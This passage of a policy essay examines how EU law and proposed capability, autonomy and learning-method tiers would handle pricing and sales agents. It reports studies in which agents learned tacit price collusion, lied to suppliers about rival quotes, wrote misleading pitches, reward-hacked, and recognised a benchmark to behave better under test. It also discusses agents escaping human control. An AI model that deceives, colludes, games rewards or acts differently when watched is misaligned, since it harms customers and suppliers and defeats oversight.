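A 2024 Canadian case applied the same general idea to a chatbot, under different legal rules. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot's answer was an error, not a learned sales tactic, but a customer who relies on a false answer loses money in either case.

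Consumer law protects consumers, but several of the agents that Andon Labs tested lied to suppliers about rival quotes. A supplier would have to discover the lie and then rely on contract law or the law of fraud. Fraud usually requires knowledge or recklessness, which is hard to prove when an agent invented the quote. But under English law, a supplier that agreed to a contract because of a false statement can generally claim damages unless the buyer proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

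Another gap may open as people let software shop for them. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026, and the CMA (2026) responded that the usual rules apply and that what consumers are told about a product must be clear and not misleading. Those rules plainly cover what Muse's users are told about Muse. It is less clear how they apply when a seller's program learns to write product descriptions that exploit a shopping agent's biases, as in Affonso's simulation. The description might contain no false statement, and the customer might never read it. Courts would have to decide how a test built around the average consumer applies to text that only a machine reads.

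### What falls through

If a petrol station's pricing program learns by itself to match the station opposite, competition, financial and consumer law will usually not catch it. The owner has no agreement with a rival, the price on the sign is true, and no financial rule requires a test of the program. The same is true of a marketplace pricing agent unless it contacts a competitor or misleads a buyer. Competition law also covers cartels of buyers, but advertising bidders that separately learn to bid low have no agreement either.

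Some illegal behaviour will also go unnoticed. A customer who discovers a false promise can complain, but a driver never sees what petrol would have cost under competition. Most of these laws work after the harm has happened, and authorities need some reason to open a case. Outside sectors such as finance and energy, a firm generally doesn't have to test its pricing program in a simulated market before using it, or keep records that explain its prices, so this evidence may not exist when an investigator asks for it.

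The AI Act contains one direct link to competition law, Article 74(2). It requires the national authorities that supervise AI systems to report every year to the European Commission and national competition authorities any information they come across that might matter under competition rules. For example, if an inspector examining another product noticed that competing shops feed private data into the same pricing tool, the inspector's authority would have to report it.

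The duty covers only what inspectors happen to find, however, and doesn't require them to look for collusion. Providers of high-risk systems will have to prepare technical documentation and build in automatic logging, which inspectors could examine. Providers of ordinary pricing agents have no such duties under the Act, so the systems most likely to interest a competition authority are among those inspectors will know least about.

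## Should the list of high-risk uses be kept and extended?

The EU has good reasons to keep its list of high-risk uses, at least for decisions about individual people. Adding pricing software to the list would probably do little about tacit collusion, and in most cases it would take new legislation. The high-risk duties would work better against sales agents that learn to mislead customers.

### The case for keeping the list

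How much harm an AI system does depends on whom it affects and how, so the same ranking program can be harmless in a game and damaging in a recruitment office. The use also determines what to test. An inspector who knows that a tool is used for hiring can check it for bias against older applicants, but couldn't choose a particular test knowing only that it is a "learning system".

Basing the tiers on use makes them predictable, though it also leaves out strategies that systems learn. A start-up can read Annex III before it writes any code and budget for the duties that apply. If the tier depended on what a system learned, the company might not know its duties until months after launch.

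A list of uses can also outlast a particular technology. Economists studied learned collusion mainly in Q-learning programs before they turned to language-model agents. A law that named Q-learning would have missed the newer agents, but a high-risk entry for price-setting would cover both.

The high-risk duties also do not apply to most companies. The European Commission calls the high-risk category "limited and proportionate", because it covers only systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

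In its 2026 amendment, the European Union changed deadlines, definitions and paperwork, but not the list of high-risk uses in Annex III or the rules for adding to it. It rewrote the definition of a safety component partly because the old wording risked making the high-risk class too broad.

The evidence behind the list is weaker than this defence suggests. When the Commission proposed the Act, it relied heavily on public consultations and acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then proposed further high-risk areas with little or no explanation. So the fact that petrol pricing isn't on the list doesn't show that anybody assessed it and found it safe.

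The list also classifies systems by category rather than case by case. A pricing program may be much more likely to learn to collude on a motorway with two petrol stations than in a city with 30, but an entry for petrol pricing would cover both. Case-by-case classification could treat the two differently, but a company that sold the same program to both kinds of station would no longer know its duties in advance.

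### The proposal to add pricing algorithms

Andreangeli (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, proposes extending the high-risk duties on risk management and accountability to pricing algorithms that can harm competition because they are complex, opaque and autonomous. Andreangeli argues that competition law might not cope with such systems, and that treating them as low-risk isn't always justified. The first point is persuasive, since competition law usually misses separate programs that learn to match each other's prices.

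But complexity and opacity are poor ways to identify harmful programs. The Q-learning program in the standard pricing experiment is a table of 3,375 numbers, simple enough for Lopes de Moraes and De Losso to work out exactly what each pair of programs had learned. A hand-written rule that matches every price cut within minutes can also keep prices high, and it is so simple that it probably isn't AI under the Act. A complex neural network that sets prices for a shop with dozens of competitors, on the other hand, may be harmless.

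The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the 2026 amendment mostly moved deadlines and left the design flaws in place. Technical standards are unfinished and must cover fields as different as healthcare and policing. Few inspection bodies are qualified to assess products that fall under several EU laws. She warns that this uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time.

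Raposo's warning also matters for pricing software, which she doesn't discuss. If the high-risk duties drove smaller suppliers out of business, more competing shops would use the same few pricing programs. Competition authorities already worry about rivals that share a supplier.

Raposo praises the amendment's ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent for fixing a specific and demonstrable problem. Tacit collusion between learning programs is specific enough, but researchers have demonstrated it only in simulations, and it is doubtful that the high-risk duties would fix it.

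### What the Commission can add by itself

The Commission can add a use to Annex III through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. Article 7 allows this only for systems meant for one of the eight existing areas. The system must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that posed by systems already on the list.

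The limit to existing areas rules out most of the five test cases. Petrol, second-hand goods, ordinary advertising and snacks don't belong to any of the eight areas. The electricity bidder might fit under critical infrastructure. Essential services probably has the most room for additions, because Recital 58 of the Act gives housing, electricity and telecommunications as examples. Software that sets rents or household electricity prices could arguably fit there.

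It is less clear that higher prices count as the right kind of harm. Recital 48 mentions consumer protection among the rights at stake, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights calls for a high level of it. But the Charter states this as an aim for EU policy and does not give each customer a right to a competitive price. The harm must also be as serious as that from systems already on the list, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare payment. Overpriced petrol probably would not meet that standard. The argument is stronger for necessities, because a family that can't afford heating may fall ill.

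To judge the risk, the Commission has to consider 11 criteria. Some of them favour adding pricing software:

- How autonomously does the system act, and can a person override it? Autonomy doesn't affect the class of a system under the current list, but it does count when the Commission considers an addition.
- How many people could it affect?
- Can those people avoid the result? Drivers can't easily do so if every station in town uses similar software.

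Other criteria make it harder to justify adding pricing software to the list. The Commission must consider whether the use has already caused harm or led to serious concerns, for example in documented complaints, but studies of real markets haven't shown that pricing software learned to collude. The Commission must also consider benefits, and pricing software can help shops sell food before it spoils.

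Another criterion is how well existing EU law prevents the harm or provides redress. Competition law rarely applies to tacit collusion, which is a reason to add pricing software to the list. Consumer law already prohibits false claims by sales agents, which counts against adding them.

*Article 112* provides a slower route to larger changes. The Commission must review Annex III every year. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether the areas in Annex III should be broadened or new ones added. The first report is due only eight months after the duties for Annex III systems begin, so the Commission will have little experience to draw on.

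Parliament and the Council would have to approve adding any new area to the list, such as pricing in markets with few sellers. They would also need to amend Article 9, whose risk-management duty covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Otherwise the provider of a listed pricing program could comply without addressing the risk of high prices. The EU took more than three years to pass the original Act but only about eight months to pass the 2026 amendment, so lawmakers can act quickly when they agree.

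### Would the high-risk duties reveal tacit collusion?

If lawmakers added petrol pricing to the list, the provider would assess its own system, as most providers of Annex III systems will, unless lawmakers also required an outside inspection. The main requirements are in Articles 9 to 15.

Article 9 requires risk management, including tests against measures and thresholds that the provider sets in advance to suit the system's intended purpose. The obvious measure for a pricing program is profit, and a program that has learned to collude may score better on it than one that competes. If lawmakers had listed petrol pricing specifically because of collusion, the provider would also have to test for collusion, but the result would depend on which rival the provider chose for the test.

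In the earlier example of two petrol stations, a station always earns more on any given day by pricing low. The program therefore learns to price low against a simulated rival that never reacts, and it passes the test. It learns to keep its price high only against a rival that responds to cuts.

Testing against an unfamiliar learning program can also be misleading, because the high prices in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiments largely disappeared when programs were paired with new ones. A provider could train two copies together if it supplies both stations, but otherwise it has no access to the other station's software.

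Article 10 sets quality standards for training, validation and testing data. Under the 2026 wording, the standards apply "whenever such data sets are used". A Q-learning program that starts with an empty table and learns from live sales has no training data set to inspect. A language-model agent may have learned to avoid price wars by training on ordinary business writing, and that writing could be accurate and representative.

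Article 11 requires technical documentation, including what the system optimises. An investigator would learn that the program maximises profit and takes rivals' prices into account, which is also true of many harmless pricing tools. The provider writes the first version of this documentation before the product goes on sale, when the program may not yet have interacted with the rival it will learn to collude with.

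Article 12 requires automatic logs, which would probably help an investigator most. A station's log could show how its program reacted to each change in the rival's price, but not how the rival's program would have reacted to a price cut that never happened.

Companies generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. A program that changes prices every five minutes sets about 52,000 prices in that time, but pairs of programs in a typical setting of the standard experiment needed 850,000 rounds to settle. If a company keeps only six months of logs, they might cover only the last 6% or so of the learning. The logs would be more useful for a language-model agent, which can reach high prices within a day or two.

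Under Article 13, the provider has to tell the buyer about the system's limitations and foreseeable risks. The buyer is the petrol station's owner, and drivers would not receive this information. The owner profits from the high prices, so a warning that the program may stop undercutting rivals could help to sell it.

Human oversight under Article 14 has a similar weakness. The person overseeing the system must be able to monitor it, notice anomalies and stop it. But the price on the screen looks ordinary and profits are healthy, so that person sees no reason to intervene.

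Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a colluding program may do well on all three. One of its rules comes close to covering collusion, because it requires providers of systems that keep learning after they go on sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Two pricing programs form a feedback loop of this kind, since each one's price becomes the other's input. However, a price that is too high for every driver isn't biased in the usual sense, and half of the loop runs through another company's software.

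Outside these seven articles, Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. This duty fits tacit collusion best, although a provider would usually see only the rival's prices. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, providers must also investigate any serious incident they report. A price that rises gradually over several months is unlikely to count as a serious incident.

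Extra record-keeping could make collusion easier. A supplier that serves competing shops might hold detailed logs of all the shops' pricing decisions, much like the competitors' private data that RealPage's software may no longer use to set rents. Lawmakers would need to stop suppliers from using those logs to set prices.

Some legal scholars propose duties that don't depend on the provider's assessment. *Algorithmic Collusion*, an article on EU competition law, combines compliance by design with a duty to correct anti-competitive results, even if the company followed the guidelines when it programmed the software. The duty to correct could cover strategies that a program learns after its release, but someone would first have to show that the price was too high. Brambilla (2026), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, calls for limits on how companies design algorithms, along with mandatory audits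 and compliance certificates. An outside auditor with the right powers could obtain both stations' programs and run them together, which neither provider can do alone.

### Would they work better for sales agents?

The high-risk duties are a much better fit for a sales agent that learns to mislead, because its provider can find the problem without anyone else's software. To meet Article 9, the provider could have the agent talk to simulated customers and compare every claim with the product records. A limit of one misleading pitch per 100 would have caught the change in Qwen, one of El and Zou's models, whose rate rose from just below that limit to just above it.

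The data rules in Article 10 would help if the provider trained the agent on successful sales conversations. Checking how the provider chose those conversations might reveal that false claims were more common in the successful ones. The documentation under Article 11 would show whether the provider had rewarded sales alone or had also penalised false claims. If the logs under Article 12 included the conversations, an inspector could use that day's stock records to check a claim that only one item was left.

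The remaining duties also have a clearer purpose here. A shop warned under Article 13 has a reason to act, because it is responsible for false statements to its customers. Human oversight is more realistic, because a manager can recognise a lie in a conversation far more easily than an inflated price on a screen. Accuracy under Article 15 also has an obvious meaning: the agent shouldn't say one item is left when there are 40.

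Several of the agents in Andon Labs' tests lied to suppliers, and a provider that tests only conversations with customers would still miss such lies. An agent may also behave better in a test than in the shop.

The Commission could probably add some sales agents to the list without new legislation. Agents that sell loans, insurance or household energy contracts arguably fall within the area of essential services, and a customer they mislead could lose their savings or be unable to heat their home. The list now covers software that judges creditworthiness or prices health insurance, but not software that only persuades people to sign a contract. The snack-selling agent would still not be classed as high-risk.

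The main objection to this narrower extension is that consumer law already prohibits the lies. But that law is mostly enforced after a customer has lost money.

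## Would sorting systems by capability or autonomy work better?

Sorting AI systems by capability would cover some language-model agents but miss small pricing programs. Sorting them by autonomy or learning method could cover those programs, but also many harmless ones. A rule based on both how a system works and where it operates looks more promising, and EU financial law already contains one.

Most of the people behind these schemes wanted to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control. Their proposals fit petrol pricing badly, which is no criticism of them but matters to anyone who hopes a capability tier would fill the gaps in the EU's list of high-risk uses.

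### The EU's class for the most capable models

The AI Act already sorts general-purpose models by capability. A model is classed as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, cites a rule of thumb that estimates that figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of word fragments in the training text, then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold. Meta trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on a similar amount of text, but it has 8 billion parameters, so its total is about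 7 × 10²³, a fourteenth of the threshold. The smaller model is one of the two that El and Zou trained to win customers, and it wrote more misleading sales pitches afterwards.

The European Commission can also place a model in the class without relying on the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach is the most relevant criterion for pricing, because one model could lead thousands of shops to price in the same way. But only general-purpose models can enter the class, so a Q-learning program would stay out however widely it was used.

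The duties fall on the model's developer, not the shop that uses it. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting these duties (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), looks beyond capability. Its possible sources of systemic risk include ten propensities, meaning things that a model tends to do when left to act. Several come close to the learned strategies in the experiments:

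- "colluding" with other AI models or systems;
- using capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive;
- lawlessness, which includes disregard for "legal duties that would be imposed on similarly situated persons";
- conflict with other AI models or systems.

The Code doesn't define "colluding", so the word could include tacit collusion. Lawlessness probably doesn't include it, because two petrol station owners who separately decide to match each other's prices break no legal duty. The Code's definition of deception suits software well because it doesn't require anyone to establish what the model believed. It covers model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", and an agent that regularly invents rival quotes would easily meet that definition.

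Developers only have to consider the propensities on this list as possible causes of a systemic risk. The list would be a good basis for regulating sales agents if a bad propensity were enough to trigger a duty to fix it. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and tacit collusion is not, since a table of 3,375 numbers can keep prices high.

The Code names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so lying to one supplier about the price of soda doesn't count.

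A developer could still reasonably assess pricing as a systemic risk because of its scale, though the Code doesn't clearly require this. If tens of thousands of shops used one model that tended to keep prices high, the model would affect the whole market. The Code lists economic security as an example of what further risks might affect, and interactions between AI systems as a possible source of those risks.

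The Code's testing rules are stricter than anything that applies to ordinary pricing software. Tests must match the model's expected use, including its tools, and developers must try to prevent the model from deceiving its testers. Qualified outsiders must normally run tests too. A developer can skip the outside tests for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks and have no known differences, including in its propensities, that would materially raise the risk.

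The word "known" matters a great deal here. In the vending tests, GPT-6 Sol earned less than GPT-6 Astra but lied to suppliers, which Astra never did. A developer that compared only the two models' abilities would have no reason to suspect that they differed in honesty.

### What computing power leaves out

Training computation is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training begins. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* accepts that rules based on this measure have advantages that many alternatives lack, but warns that training computation has become a less reliable guide to what models can do. One reason, according to Osogami, is that much of an agent's reasoning ability now comes from computation during use. He also calls thresholds such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ arbitrary.

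A debate between OpenAI and Anthropic has exposed a related weakness. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies pause at common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant.

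Loss is not the same thing as computing power, but both try to sum up a model's training in one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

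A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

This gap matters even more for learned strategies than for capability. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, so a model that had learned to cheat and one that hadn't could have the same pretraining loss. A limit on pretraining could also make the problem worse because, as Lorica notes, developers would have an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning.

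The EU's threshold avoids part of this problem by counting all the computation used in training. But a little extra training can greatly change a model's behaviour. Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on just over a thousand examples of cheating, which added almost nothing to the total, and the model then gamed new tasks.

More efficient training also makes a fixed compute threshold less effective. Faisal reports that Kaplan repeated a disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These models can still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but they would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold that some researchers have recommended.

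In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to exceed 10²⁶. He also guessed that methods introduced in 2026 had made training about three times as efficient. If so, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train would now take about 0.7 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold for the EU's presumption, with no loss of capability.

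As Faisal describes it, Kaplan's alternative would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would be a better guide to the most capable models, but none of the three parts checks whether a model lies to suppliers or fixes prices. The vending tests also showed that capability can't be used as a measure of honesty.

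### Banning agents that tests can't clear

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose the strictest scheme. They are concerned with agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people can. If developers train such an agent to maximise a reward that they can withhold, the agent has a strong incentive to end people's control over it. Long-term planning agents trained without reinforcement learning generally have a similar incentive, because people can interfere with almost any plan.

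Testing might not reveal the danger. Osogami says a test in the real world could cause irreversible harm, while in an artificial setting the agent might recognise the test and behave well. It might also behave well until some date after its release. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Governments would control the resources needed to build them and require developers to report their activities. A system would count as dangerously capable if its training used enough resources to make the dangerous abilities possible, so this scheme also depends partly on computing power.

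The ban would cover none of the five test cases. A Q-learning program in the standard experiment gives weight to future profit, but it can distinguish only 225 situations and choose among 15 prices. The traders that learned to inflate bubbles planned further ahead, but only within one simulated market. A vending agent may plan for a whole year, but running a snack machine does not require planning beyond human ability.

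The argument about testing still applies to these systems. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending benchmark and traded cautiously, so its results are weak evidence of how it would behave in a real business. Yet the same benchmark exposed lying by several other models. Tests of ordinary agents can therefore miss problems and still be useful. A ban makes sense where a single missed failure could be catastrophic, but overcharging for petrol is neither catastrophic nor irreversible.

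### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami would regulate advanced agents by the length of the action sequences they carry out without human involvement. He reasons that developers can usually spot and remove a single harmful action, and that a few actions in a row add little risk. But nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions, all chosen to serve a goal, will be safe together.

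In the simplest version of the rule, regulators set the limit based on experience. If they know that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, they can allow 100, and so on. They could also allow a longer sequence if it closely resembles one known to be safe. An agent's actions are easy to record, unlike many of its effects on the world.

He considers regulating the computation an agent performs during use, but finds that computation hard to define. An agent can store its reasoning for later, so it is unclear where one run ends and the next begins. Several people can run the same agent at once without knowing about each other, which makes it more likely that one copy will find a harmful loophole. Training and use are also harder to tell apart when an agent keeps learning.

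Osogami is mainly worried about human extinction, but his reasoning also fits pricing well, because one high price proves nothing and the harm comes from a long series of them. A petrol station that reprices every five minutes takes 288 actions a day, so a limit of 1,000 actions would bring in a person about every three and a half days.

That person would see an ordinary price and probably approve it. The interruption wouldn't erase the program's table, so the program would keep using the strategy it had learned. Comparing new sequences with safe ones wouldn't help much if prices rose slowly, because each day's prices would resemble the previous day's.

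The limit would also have to be very low for language-model agents. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, agents reached high prices within a few dozen rounds. To step in before then, a regulator might have to set the limit at around 20 actions, which would mean an approval every 100 minutes. If the law covered simple programs as well as advanced agents, the same limit would apply to a greenhouse heater that adjusts itself all night.

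### Measuring agency inside a language model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to measure an agent's tendency to act on its own separately from its intelligence. They divide agency into three parts:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently the agent sticks to the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking for guidance.
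- Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues its goal when its first attempts fail.

To measure each part of agency, developers would train simple classifiers on the model's internal activity while it works through suitable tasks. They would then adjust that activity to raise or lower each part on a "slider" from −1 to 1. This technique resembles the steering in the DeepSeek pricing experiments.

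Regulators could use the measurements to require tests before release, set stricter limits for sensitive fields, impose an absolute ceiling to prevent disasters, and require insurance whose price rises with the agent's measured agency.

Internal measurements are attractive because they might reveal what an agent's written reasoning doesn't. In the DeepSeek experiments, for instance, other models that read the agents' reasoning didn't notice the effects of steering. But the researchers looked for internal activity linked to profit, not agency. Nobody has shown that an agent with less agency would collude less, and Boddy and Joseph say their approach still needs testing.

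The effect could go either way. Lee found that Gemini and Claude sellers kept prices high partly because they rarely changed them. That looks like rigidity, so less rigidity might lower prices. But a seller that gave up easily might also stop looking for profitable price cuts.

The scheme also requires access to the model's internal activity. A shop that rents a model over the internet doesn't have this access, so the model's supplier would have to take the measurements. A Q-learning program has no language model to measure.

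### Profiles with four dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents along four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the capacity to affect the surrounding world. Goal complexity is how elaborate the agent's goals can be, and generality is how many kinds of task it can handle. The paper gives profiles, with a grade on each dimension, for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, a version of Claude that can use tools, and Waymo's driverless cars.

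For autonomy, they adapt the scale engineers use for cars, which runs from no automation to full self-driving. An agent that follows a fixed workflow might need little oversight, while one that acts independently might need rigorous safety checks and monitoring. They argue that a law without this distinction would burden some agents needlessly and leave dangerous gaps for others. Their framework describes agents but doesn't specify which grades should trigger which duties.

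The profiles give the vending agent much higher grades than the petrol-station program. The vending agent chooses stock, negotiates with suppliers, answers customers and sets prices. The petrol program has high autonomy if nobody approves its prices, but it pursues one simple goal and can only set petrol prices. A regulator who added up the grades would conclude that the petrol program needed little attention, even though simple programs like it produced some of the clearest examples of tacit collusion.

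Autonomy also needs a careful definition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews 21 works on the subject and notes that many of them draw on a textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. By that definition, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning.

The two definitions can lead to opposite classifications. Suppose a manager must approve every price that a Q-learning program suggests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would give the program a low grade for autonomy, but it is highly autonomous by the textbook definition because it started with an empty table and worked out its strategy alone. A hand-written rule that matches rivals' prices without approval would get a high grade from them but has little autonomy by the textbook definition. The textbook definition is more useful for finding learned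 strategies, because a firm could escape a law based on the other one by having an employee click "approve".

### Sorting by how a system learns

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) suggests that lawmakers should decide which risks they want to reduce and then define a law's scope by what causes those risks. The cause may be how a system is made, what people use it for or what it can do. Reinforcement learning is one of the paper's examples of a risky way to make a system, because systems trained this way can exploit loopholes in their rewards or cause damage that the reward ignores.

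He judges each kind of definition by whether it covers too much or too little, and whether it is precise, understandable, practical and flexible. A definition based on technique is precise, since a developer can easily tell whether a system uses reinforcement learning. But it covers too much, because it includes game-playing programs that need no regulation. It also covers too little, because no single technique accounts for all the relevant risks.

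Reinforcement learning is the only criterion in these schemes that clearly covers the petrol-station program, and it would also cover advertising and electricity bidding programs that learn the same way. But the category would be much less useful because it would include most language-model agents and nearly every chatbot, since developers now routinely use reinforcement learning in later training.

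The definition might also miss some agents that learn to mislead. El and Zou trained models to imitate the sales pitches that customers preferred, and misleading pitches became more common, even though this training is arguably not reinforcement learning. If the duties were expensive, suppliers would have a reason to switch to such methods.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a duty that would suit this category. A reward report explains what a system is rewarded for, why its designers chose that reward, what might go wrong and how they will check. The designers update the report as the system changes and record those changes. The AI Act's technical documentation must also stay up to date, but it centres on the product that goes on sale, while a reward report follows what the system does afterwards.

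For the shop that rewards its agent for closing complaints within an hour, a reward report would have to explain that closed complaints are a proxy for customers helped, and that the agent might close complaints without reading them. A sensible report would track both the number of complaints closed and the number of customers helped. In the earlier example, the score rose while fewer customers got help in time, so anyone who compared the two numbers would see the problem.

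A reward report is less revealing for a petrol station, because the reward is profit, which is what the owner wants. The report would be useful only if it also tracked the harm to drivers, for example by comparing prices with those in similar towns.

### The five cases compared

The table shows the result of applying each scheme to the five test cases, assuming that the petrol program and both bidders are small reinforcement-learning programs and that the marketplace and vending agents run on large language models.

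| Scheme | Petrol program | Marketplace agent | Advertising bidder | Electricity bidder | Vending agent | What it covers needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of high-risk uses | No | No | Only for job advertisements | No | Only if it manages staff | A health-insurance formula that never reacts to rivals |
| EU class for models with systemic risk | No | The underlying model, if advanced enough | No | No | The underlying model, if advanced enough | A leading model that only summarises documents |
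| Ban by Cohen and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | Any highly capable planner that would have been safe |
| Action limits by Osogami | Only if extended to simple programs | Yes, if it acts alone for long | Only if extended to simple programs | Only if extended to simple programs | Yes, if it acts alone for long | A greenhouse heater, if extended to simple programs |
| Agency limits by Boddy and Joseph | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | A persistent but honest research assistant |
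| Reinforcement learning, from Schuett | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Usually | Game-playing programs and most chatbots |
| Profiles by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Only if autonomy alone counts | Probably | Only if autonomy alone counts | Only if autonomy alone counts | Probably | AlphaGo, if autonomy alone counts |

"Needlessly" refers here only to learned strategies. There are good reasons to regulate health-insurance pricing, such as preventing discrimination, and a leading model now used to summarise documents could later do something dangerous.

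A "yes" means that a scheme would cover the system, but the scheme's duties might not prevent the harm. Several schemes cover the vending agent, but its owner could meet an action limit by having an employee glance at the accounts twice a week, and the agent would keep lying to suppliers.

### Why the petrol-station program is the hardest case

A colluding Q-learning program uses far too little computation to reach the EU's threshold. In each round of the standard experiment, two programs look up a row of 15 numbers, choose a price and update one cell, and the simulation works out their sales. Allowing a generous thousand calculations per round, the 850,000 rounds needed in a typical setting add up to roughly 850 million calculations, which an ordinary laptop could do in about a second. The EU's threshold is more than ten million billion times higher.

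Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A limit of a billion calculations would still miss this program, while covering the software behind spam filters and photo apps. More advanced pricing programs use small neural networks and need more computation, but are still far below the threshold.

Other measures of ability wouldn't flag the program either. Its finished table takes up about 27 kilobytes, less than most photographs. The program can only choose one of 15 prices. It can't use language or tools, so it would score zero on any general test of capability.

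Even a better measure of a program's capability, autonomy or agency couldn't show on its own whether the program will collude, because high prices depend on the pair of programs and the market they trade in. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, most of the collusion disappeared, although the programs themselves hadn't changed. Any score based on one program alone would have been the same in both pairings.

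### Combining how a system works with where it operates

That result supports the most common objection to capability tiers, that capability is a poor guide to harm without context. Schuett points out that industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, but pose very different risks. Likewise, a pricing program is probably riskier on a motorway with two petrol stations than in a large city.

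The objection is weaker for language models, because one model may be used in thousands of settings and keep some of the same habits across them. The developer can test for a tendency to lie once, before release, while most shops lack the skill and access to do so. The experiments in which cheating on harmless tasks led to worse behaviour elsewhere are another reason to test the model itself, although researchers haven't shown that a habit learned in sales spreads to serious work. Context still matters, since Fish and colleagues changed the prices their agents set with a few lines of instructions that a developer would never see.

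Few of these schemes rely on capability or autonomy alone. Boddy and Joseph would set stricter agency limits in riskier fields, and suggest using the AI Act's risk categories to identify those fields. Epoch AI recommends better metrics and broader evaluations alongside computing power, as well as rules for applications or organisations. Schuett prefers definitions that combine several elements, such as facial recognition for law enforcement that uses supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples.

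A definition of this kind could work for pricing. It might cover software that sets prices or bids, adjusts them to increase profit, and operates in a market with few competitors. The first condition excludes game-playing programs, the second excludes a spreadsheet that adds 20% to costs, and the third excludes pricing software used by a small shop with dozens of online rivals.

The second element would need careful wording. If it required the software to learn from rewards while in use, it would not cover a language-model agent that can already avoid price wars when it is deployed. A requirement that the software observe rivals' prices would exclude programs like those of Banchio and Skrzypacz, which learned to bid low without any record of their rival's bids. Referring to the pursuit of profit instead would cover both.

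EU financial law shows that such a combination is practical. Its duty to test trading algorithms depends on how they operate but applies only within one sector, so firms can tell in advance whether it covers them. The duty applies only when people have little or no involvement. That condition would be a mistake in petrol pricing, because a firm could escape the duty by adding a meaningless approval step.

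The number of competitors is the hardest element to apply. A software supplier doesn't know how many petrol stations stand near each customer, and the number can change after the sale. A competition authority could solve this by studying how competition works in particular markets, such as motorway petrol or a particular electricity region, and naming those the rule covers. Only firms in those markets would have to test their pricing software. Britain's CMA and Germany's competition authority already investigate whole markets, so they have much of the necessary expertise.

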